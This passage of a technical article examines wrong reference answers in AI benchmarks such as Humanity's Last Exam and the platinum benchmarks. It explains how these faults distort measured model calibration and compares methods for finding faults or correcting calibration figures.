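The selection of questions explains some of that result. Suppose a single model had served as the filter and had answered all 70,000 submissions with 90% confidence. It would have been right on 57,000 of them, or 81%, and overconfident by 9 points. On the 13,000 it got wrong, which are the ones that passed the filter, it would have been overconfident by 90 points. The early figures therefore show that models did not recognise the questions they would fail, but they are weak evidence of how overconfident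 the same models were on unselected questions.

### How many of HLE's answers are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used its literature-search agent and independent experts to check the answers to HLE's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

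HLE's organisers, Phan and colleagues, replied with their own reviews in a revised version of their paper. They estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of HLE's answers overall and about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. With a single reviewer, the rate was 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Reviewers also make mistakes on questions this hard, so the lower rates from several reviewers are probably more accurate. Even so, 15.4% is about five times OpenAI's estimate for SimpleQA.

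Physics questions seem to have similar errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions that require multi-step reasoning and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such questions could be anywhere from 10% to 25%. Other questions had several defensible answers. For example, the answer to a question about metal fatigue depends on the assumed maximum number of load cycles. The reference answer assumes ten million, but one million is equally standard.

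*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the whole benchmark. Teams of experts, assisted by models, judged 668 questions to be sound, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the worked solution, which graders never see, so they don't count as faults here. Among the faulty answers, plain errors were by far the most common, whereas the main problem in SimpleQA was ambiguity. Plain errors made up 97% of the answer faults in biology and medicine.

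### Calibration before and after the repairs

Zhai and colleagues ran the same models on the text-only questions before and after revision. These are four of their results, first for all the questions and then for those whose wording or answer they had changed:

| Model | Accuracy, all | Calibration error, all | Accuracy, changed | Calibration error, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 |
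| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 |

For every model, calibration error fell by about as many points as accuracy rose. Mathematically, this is expected when models are overconfident and their confidence stays the same while the labels improve. On the full set, average confidence hardly changed.

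We can use the accuracies to estimate what share of the questions the researchers changed in a way that could affect scores. GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 on the full set. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the total. The same calculation gives the same share for most of the other models.

This still does not isolate the effect of label errors, because the researchers also rewrote some of the questions and the models answered those again. On questions with faulty wording, average confidence rose by 2 to 11 points after the repair. The repairs may also favour the models. Disagreement between models and the reference helped to flag questions for review, and the experts could see models' proposed answers when they chose a correction. If the experts sometimes accepted a convincing wrong answer, the results overstate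 both the rise in accuracy and the fall in calibration error.

Taken at face value, the repairs removed between an eighth and a fifth of each model's calibration error, so most of the overconfidence measured on HLE does not come from the faults that Zhai and colleagues repaired. Some of the remaining overconfidence may come from the 689 uncertain questions, and some from how the organisers selected questions.

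The organisers now maintain a corrected version called HLE-Rolling, last updated on September 17, 2026. They present it as a replacement for the original set once models reach its "noise ceiling", the score at which faulty items prevent further progress. If 15.4% of the reference answers are wrong and models never give those same wrong answers, the ceiling is about 85%. The leading model on Scale Labs' board scores 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39.

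The next two models have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51. Both answered the same questions, so faulty items cannot plausibly explain the 31-point difference, though they could account for much of the error of 20. If repairs reduced each model's error by 8 points, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6, the reduction would be a fifth of the leader's error and two fifths of the second model's.

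## Finding faulty references and correcting calibration figures

Experts repaired Humanity's Last Exam by reviewing all of its questions, but few researchers have the resources to do this for every benchmark they use. Methods that take less work either direct reviewers to the items most likely to be faulty or leave the labels unchanged and correct the calibration figure for an estimated error rate. Most searches for faults begin with items where models disagree with the reference. Reviewers then have much less to read, but the repaired labels depend on which models were used to select the items.

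### Reading every question a model gets wrong

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked fifteen older benchmarks, taking random samples from the large ones. They gave every question to several leading models of the time, then read each one that at least one model had apparently got wrong. They removed badly written questions, corrected wrong references, and called the results "platinum" benchmarks. These are seven of the fifteen:

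| Benchmark | Questions | Badly written | Wrong reference | Apparent errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 250 | 66 | 6 | 91% |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 | 82% |
| DROP (reading) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |
| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| Winograd (pronouns) | 200 | 5 | 0 | 10% |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |

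Of the HotpotQA questions, 29% were faulty, as were 36% of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. The paper's text gives a figure of "up to 30%" for the reading sets, which does not match its own counts. Most of the faulty questions were so open-ended that nobody could list every acceptable answer. SQuAD 2.0 also includes deliberately unanswerable questions, some of them nonsensical, such as "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" Plainly wrong references were much rarer, at 2.4% in HotpotQA.

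On eight of the 14 benchmarks that allow the comparison, faulty items caused more than half of the models' apparent errors. The HotpotQA result matters most for calibration, because RLCR and ConfTuner train on that set. The average model seemed to get about 26 of the 250 original questions wrong, but made only two or three real errors on the 184 that remained. If most of its other rejected answers were defensible, alpha on HotpotQA is close to 10%, not the 5% assumed earlier for RLCR. At RLCR's measured accuracy of 62%, the false gap would then be about seven points instead of three. (Training on HotpotQA may teach a model which of several defensible answers the references prefer, which would lower alpha.)

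Vendrow and colleagues nevertheless warn against dismissing the last few percent of errors as label noise. Almost every model they tested still made real mistakes on almost every cleaned set. Several failed to work out that stirring coffee with a pen had filled the coffee with ink. Reading the real errors also revealed patterns, such as three models naming the first event more than 85% of the time when asked which of two events happened second. A researcher who blamed all remaining errors on the benchmark would miss such failures and excuse any overconfidence that came with them.

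### What this kind of review misses

The fault counts are lower bounds, because nobody read the questions on which every model agreed with the reference. All the models may interpret an ambiguous question as its author did, or repeat the same false answer. Using more models makes this less likely. If each of ten models independently had an even chance of repeating a false reference, all ten would do so about one time in a thousand. But models learn from much the same text, so their mistakes are not independent.

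The problem is worse if reviewers read only the answers marked wrong, as Meyer and colleagues did with TriviaQA. Suppose a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and states 90% confidence in each. The grader marks 45 of the right answers wrong and 10 of the wrong answers right, so measured accuracy is 86.5%. The reviewers will correct the 45 but miss the 10, which raises measured accuracy to 91%, one point above the true figure. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it looks overconfident by 3.5 points before the review and underconfident by one point afterward.

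Even a full expert review leaves some errors. Vendrow and colleagues compared their verdicts with those in MMLU-Redux on 100 questions that both teams had checked, and the two teams agreed on all but one. In that case, the MMLU-Redux annotator had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

### When most models disagree with the reference

It might seem safer to flag a question only if many models agree on the same alternative answer. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tried this on eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models with a readable answer chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. This gave 1,140 flags. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of them against sources such as official vulnerability databases and internet standards:

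| Verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference wrong, models right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Reference right (false alarm) | 653 | 65.4% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One wrong reference gives the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data as 60 bytes instead of 52. But the models rejected nearly three correct references for every wrong one. Replacing all the rejected references with the majority answer would have raised the number of known wrong references from 254 to 669.

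The false alarms show that models often make the same mistake on hard questions. About 70% of the flags came from AthenaBench, whose questions nearly all require analysis, such as scoring the severity of a software flaw from its description. Berriche and colleagues checked only questions on which the models had disagreed with the reference answer, so they do not treat 23.8% as a fault rate for the benchmarks.

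GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers produced the flags, so it was partly judging its own objections. Two people reviewed 50 of its verdicts, confirming 46, finding two mistaken and leaving two unresolved. This is reassuring, but with only 50 cases the true share of sound verdicts could be anywhere from 81% to 97%.

### Confident models as judges of labels

A model's confidence can help separate real faults from false alarms. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, rechecked labels for whether one text is factually consistent with another by averaging the probabilities from four language models with four prompts each. Where the average implied a different label from the stored one, two experts judged the pair of texts without seeing either label.

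In 640 examples from four datasets, the models disagreed with about 182 labels, and the experts found about 84 of these to be wrong. Error rates ranged from 6% to 21% by dataset. When the models were more than 95% confident in a different label, the dataset's label was wrong more than two thirds of the time. Disagreement is therefore a better sign of a wrong label when the models are highly confident, but automatically changing every label in that group would still introduce an error up to a third of the time.

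A model used to find faulty references must itself be calibrated. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) shows why with an artificial dataset in which one class makes up 10% of the examples. The researchers mislabelled five examples in each class and listed the ten labels in which a classifier had the least confidence. Before calibration, all ten belonged to the small class, because the classifier was underconfident about it. After calibration, the list included both classes. On 19 tabular and text datasets with realistic label errors, removing the suspect examples produced better classifiers when the detectors had been calibrated. An uncalibrated model could similarly flag correct references on a benchmark's rare subjects.

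This is circular, because calibrating the judge requires trustworthy labels. Chibane and colleagues report that their method also works when calibration labels are noisy or scarce, though they studied ordinary classifiers rather than question answering.

A more serious circle arises if researchers then use the repaired labels to measure the calibration of the models that helped repair them. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in 1,000 answers, 900 of them are right, and every reference is sound. It is overconfident by five points. A judge from the same family confidently repeats 40 of its 100 mistakes, and the researchers accept the judge's corrections. Measured accuracy rises to 94%, and most of the overconfidence disappears from the figures. Confident mistakes are what a calibration test most needs to count, and this procedure is especially likely to erase them. (LWCal has the same weakness,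 because it gives little weight to labels that contradict a confident model.)

Human review reduces the danger but does not remove it. Nahum and colleagues kept the original label wherever their group of models agreed with it, so the corrections could only help the group as a whole. GPT-4 was in the group, and its AUROC for telling consistent texts from inconsistent ones rose from 0.81 to 0.93 with the corrected labels. GPT-4o was not in the group, and its AUROC still rose from 0.81 to 0.91, so much of the gain is probably real, although the two models are closely related. DeBERTa, a smaller model trained on the original labels, fell from second to eighth of nine models. It may have learned the labels' errors, but the choice of which labels to review also put it at a disadvantage.

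The safest arrangement is to have unrelated models flag the items, have people judge them without seeing the answers, and add some unflagged items to the review to estimate what the models missed.

### Correcting the figure without relabelling

If alpha and beta are known, nobody needs to find the individual faults. The formula for observed accuracy can be solved for the true accuracy m of a row in the reliability table, where A is the observed accuracy:

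m = (A − beta)/(1 − alpha − beta).

Hanada and Futami apply the same correction to each label. A recorded label z, which is 1 or 0, becomes

u = (z − beta)/(1 − alpha − beta).

With alpha at 5% and beta at 1%, the label "right" becomes 1.053 and "wrong" becomes −0.011. These values make no sense for a single answer, but they average out correctly. The recorded label averages 1 − alpha for right answers and beta for wrong ones, and the formula turns these averages into 1 and 0. The noise-corrected ECE is the ordinary ECE computed with u in place of z.

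Correcting the Brier score requires rewriting it before replacing z with u. For a label z of 0 or 1 and a confidence c, the squared error (c − z)² equals c² + (1 − 2c)z. Replacing z with u in the second form gives the right average, but replacing it in the first does not, because u² differs from u. In principle, the same step would also repair RLCR's reward, z − (c − z)², which simplifies to 2cz − c². With u in place of z, this reward is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true probability. But it would be right only on average over many questions, and on a question with a false reference it would still favour the least confident responses.

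The correction is only as good as the rates. Suppose a model states 95% confidence and is right 91% of the time, so that it is overconfident by four points. With alpha at 5% and beta at 1%, its observed accuracy is 86.5%. Here is what a researcher would conclude with the right beta and various guesses at alpha:

| Assumed alpha | Corrected accuracy | Apparent overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.5% | 8.5 points |
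| 2% | 88.2% | 6.8 points |
| 5% (true value) | 91.0% | 4.0 points |
| 9% | 95.0% | 0 points |
| 12% | 98.3% | −3.3 points |

Each percentage point of error in alpha changes the result by about one point. Guessing 9% would make an overconfident model look perfectly calibrated, and guessing 12% would make it look underconfident. A developer could therefore get a flattering result just by assuming that many of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong.

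The method also assumes that right answers are equally likely to be marked wrong at every level of confidence. Suppose the calibrated model from the earlier example, with 1,000 answers at 95%, 70% and 40%, has all its mismarked answers at 95% confidence. Overall alpha is still 5%. Correcting every row with that figure lowers the measured ECE from 0.040 to 0.025, but the true value is 0. Measured accuracy in the 95% row remains too low, and the correction makes the other two rows too high when they were accurate before. Using one alpha for all of MMLU would fail in the same way in virology, where a third of the keys are wrong.

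### What several annotators add

One set of labels is not enough to determine its own error rates. If 86.5% of answers are marked right, the model may be right 86.5% of the time if the labels are perfect, or more often if alpha is higher. Hanada and Futami show how to determine the error rates without any known true labels, by having additional annotators each judge every answer.

With three annotators, each answer gets one of eight patterns of verdicts, such as right, right, wrong. The frequencies of these patterns add up to one, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: an alpha and a beta for each annotator, and the overall share of right answers. With two annotators, the researchers split the answers into a high-confidence and a low-confidence group. Each group gives three numbers: how often each annotator says "right" and how often both do. That makes six numbers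 for six unknowns, provided the two groups differ in true accuracy.

Both versions require that the annotators be right more often than wrong, or that at least one is known to be. They also require that the annotators' mistakes be independent given the truth, which is harder to meet. Graders that compare answers with the same reference don't make independent mistakes, so the method would correct for the graders' own errors but miss every false reference. To avoid this, the annotators would have to look up the answers separately, preferably in different sources.

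In a simulation with three independent annotators, whose error rates ranged from 6% to 18%, the corrected ECE was close to the true value but did not match it. With 8,000 examples, a perfectly calibrated model still had a corrected ECE of about 1.3 points on average. SimpleQA Verified has only 1,000 questions, so a corrected ECE of two or three points on it would be little evidence of miscalibration.

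The benefits for recalibration were larger. Hanada and Futami simulated annotators for four datasets on subjects such as income and mortgage applications. On the mortgage data, the models' average ECE was 6.4 points. Recalibrating on the averaged noisy labels raised it to 11.4, while using corrected labels lowered it to 0.8. On one dataset, however, temperature scaling with corrected labels raised ECE from 10.7 to 12.1 points.

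Another test used real human errors in sorting photographs into animals and vehicles, where the assumptions are not guaranteed to hold. Recalibrating on the annotators' average answers reduced ECE measured against those answers from 2.8 points to 0.5, but ECE measured against the original reference labels rose to 4.4. The noise-corrected ECE, computed from the annotators' answers alone, was 4.7, so it detected the worse calibration that the uncorrected ECE on those answers had missed.

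### One error rate for multiple choice

Penso's noise-robust ECE is a simpler, related method for multiple choice. It rearranges the earlier formula for wrong keys to give the true accuracy, so only the share of wrong keys has to be estimated. With four options and MMLU's estimated 1.42% of wrong keys, an observed accuracy of 90% becomes a corrected accuracy of 91.3%.

Penso tested it by recalibrating image classifiers with temperature scaling when 20% of the labels were wrong. These are the results for one type of network, as ECE in percentage points on clean test labels:

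| Images | Before | Noisy labels, no correction | Noisy labels, noise-robust ECE | Clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Skin lesions | 3.5 | 18.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Colon tissue | 11.5 | 13.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Ignoring the errors made calibration worse in all three cases, and correcting for them nearly matched clean labels, but these corrections used a known error rate. When Penso estimated the errors from the training data instead, the correction could make calibration worse. On chest X-rays with 5% wrong labels, ECE was 5.9 points with no correction and 12.8 with the estimated one. The method estimated the errors badly because more than 60% of the images belonged to a single class, "no finding". At 20% wrong labels, even the poor estimate helped, lowering ECE from 12.0 to 7.3. Question-answering benchmarks mostly have error rates closer to 5%, where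 a correction can improve calibration less and a bad estimate can easily make it worse overall.

### Auditing a random sample

The most reliable way to estimate the error rates is to draw a random sample of the model's own answers and have people check whether each is true, without seeing the reference, the label or the confidence. The sample has to include answers marked right, because beta can't be estimated without them.

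Small samples are not enough to estimate alpha precisely. If reviewers find that 5 of 100 right answers were mismarked, alpha could be from 1.6% to 11%, which covers most of the guesses in the table of assumed alphas. If they find 20 of 400, the range is still 3% to 8%.

Reviewers can learn more from the same effort by reading more of the answers marked wrong, where most of the labelling errors are. Suppose a grader marks 145 of 1,000 answers wrong. Reviewers read all 145 and a random 150 of the other 855. If they find no false answer among the 150, at most about 2% of the 855, or 17 answers, are likely to be false. With 295 reviews, they can then estimate overall accuracy to within about two points and avoid the upward bias of reading only apparent errors.

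A calibration figure needs this precision in every row of the reliability table, which takes more reviewing, but the existing labels can reduce the work. In a row with thousands of answers at 70% confidence, of which 3.5% are mislabelled, judging accuracy from a random sample of 100 reviewed answers alone gives a margin of error of nine points. Using the sample to estimate how much correcting the labels changes accuracy, and adding that change to the observed accuracy of the whole row, gives a margin of less than four. This also works when label errors depend on confidence, because each row gets its own correction. Ten rows would take 1,000 reviews, or about 83 hours at five minutes each.

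### Audit-then-score

Some answers take far longer than five minutes to check, and experts often get them wrong. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, had specialists with PhD-level training verify claims from long research reports written by AI systems, in fields where the specialists had published. Hidden among the claims were 143 with known answers. The specialists judged only 60.8% of these correctly. (Most of the hidden claims contained deliberately planted errors, so this is not their accuracy on ordinary claims.)

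The researchers therefore let the reference answers change, using a procedure they call audit-then-score. A model first checks every claim. If it disagrees with a stored verdict, it must submit evidence, which an expert compares with the stored reasoning. The verdict changes if the new case is stronger. The model gets its score only after this review. After three such rounds with increasingly capable models, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%.

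In the first audit round, experts corrected themselves on 22.4% of the hidden claims after seeing a model's correct verdict. On 2.8%, a model's wrong verdict led them to abandon a correct one. On another 11.2%, the expert and the model were both wrong, and the audit fixed none of these errors. The platinum benchmarks miss the same kind of error, but here the hidden claims make it possible to measure how often it occurs.

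Building the set of 944 claims took more than 400 hours of expert work, or about 25 minutes per claim. Most of that went into the initial verdicts:

| Round | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Initial verdicts | 621 | 65.5% |
| First audit | 361 | 21.1% |
| Second audit | 247 | 7.7% |
| Third audit | 182 | 5.7% |

These figures are for the 621 claims in the test portion. The owners of an existing benchmark already have initial answers, so they would pay only for the audits. They could also audit a random sample of the disputes. In a replay of the same data, settling half of the disputes in each round gave a final accuracy of 85.3%, and settling three quarters gave 89.5%. The models' work is cheap by comparison. The team's checker cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking ten related claims together reduced that to $0.21, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to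 76.3%.

Audit-then-score can still favour the latest model, because reviewers check only the references that the model's answers contradict and miss the false ones that its answers match. The same bias affects the team's own figures for SciFact, an older set of scientific claims, where auditing only the disagreements raised their checker's estimated accuracy from 84.6% to 94.7%. A fair comparison has to rescore every model on the same version of the benchmark, and reports of calibration figures should name that version. Huang and colleagues plan to leave most future audits to models, with experts rechecking the benchmark whenever accumulated changes exceed 5% of its verdicts.
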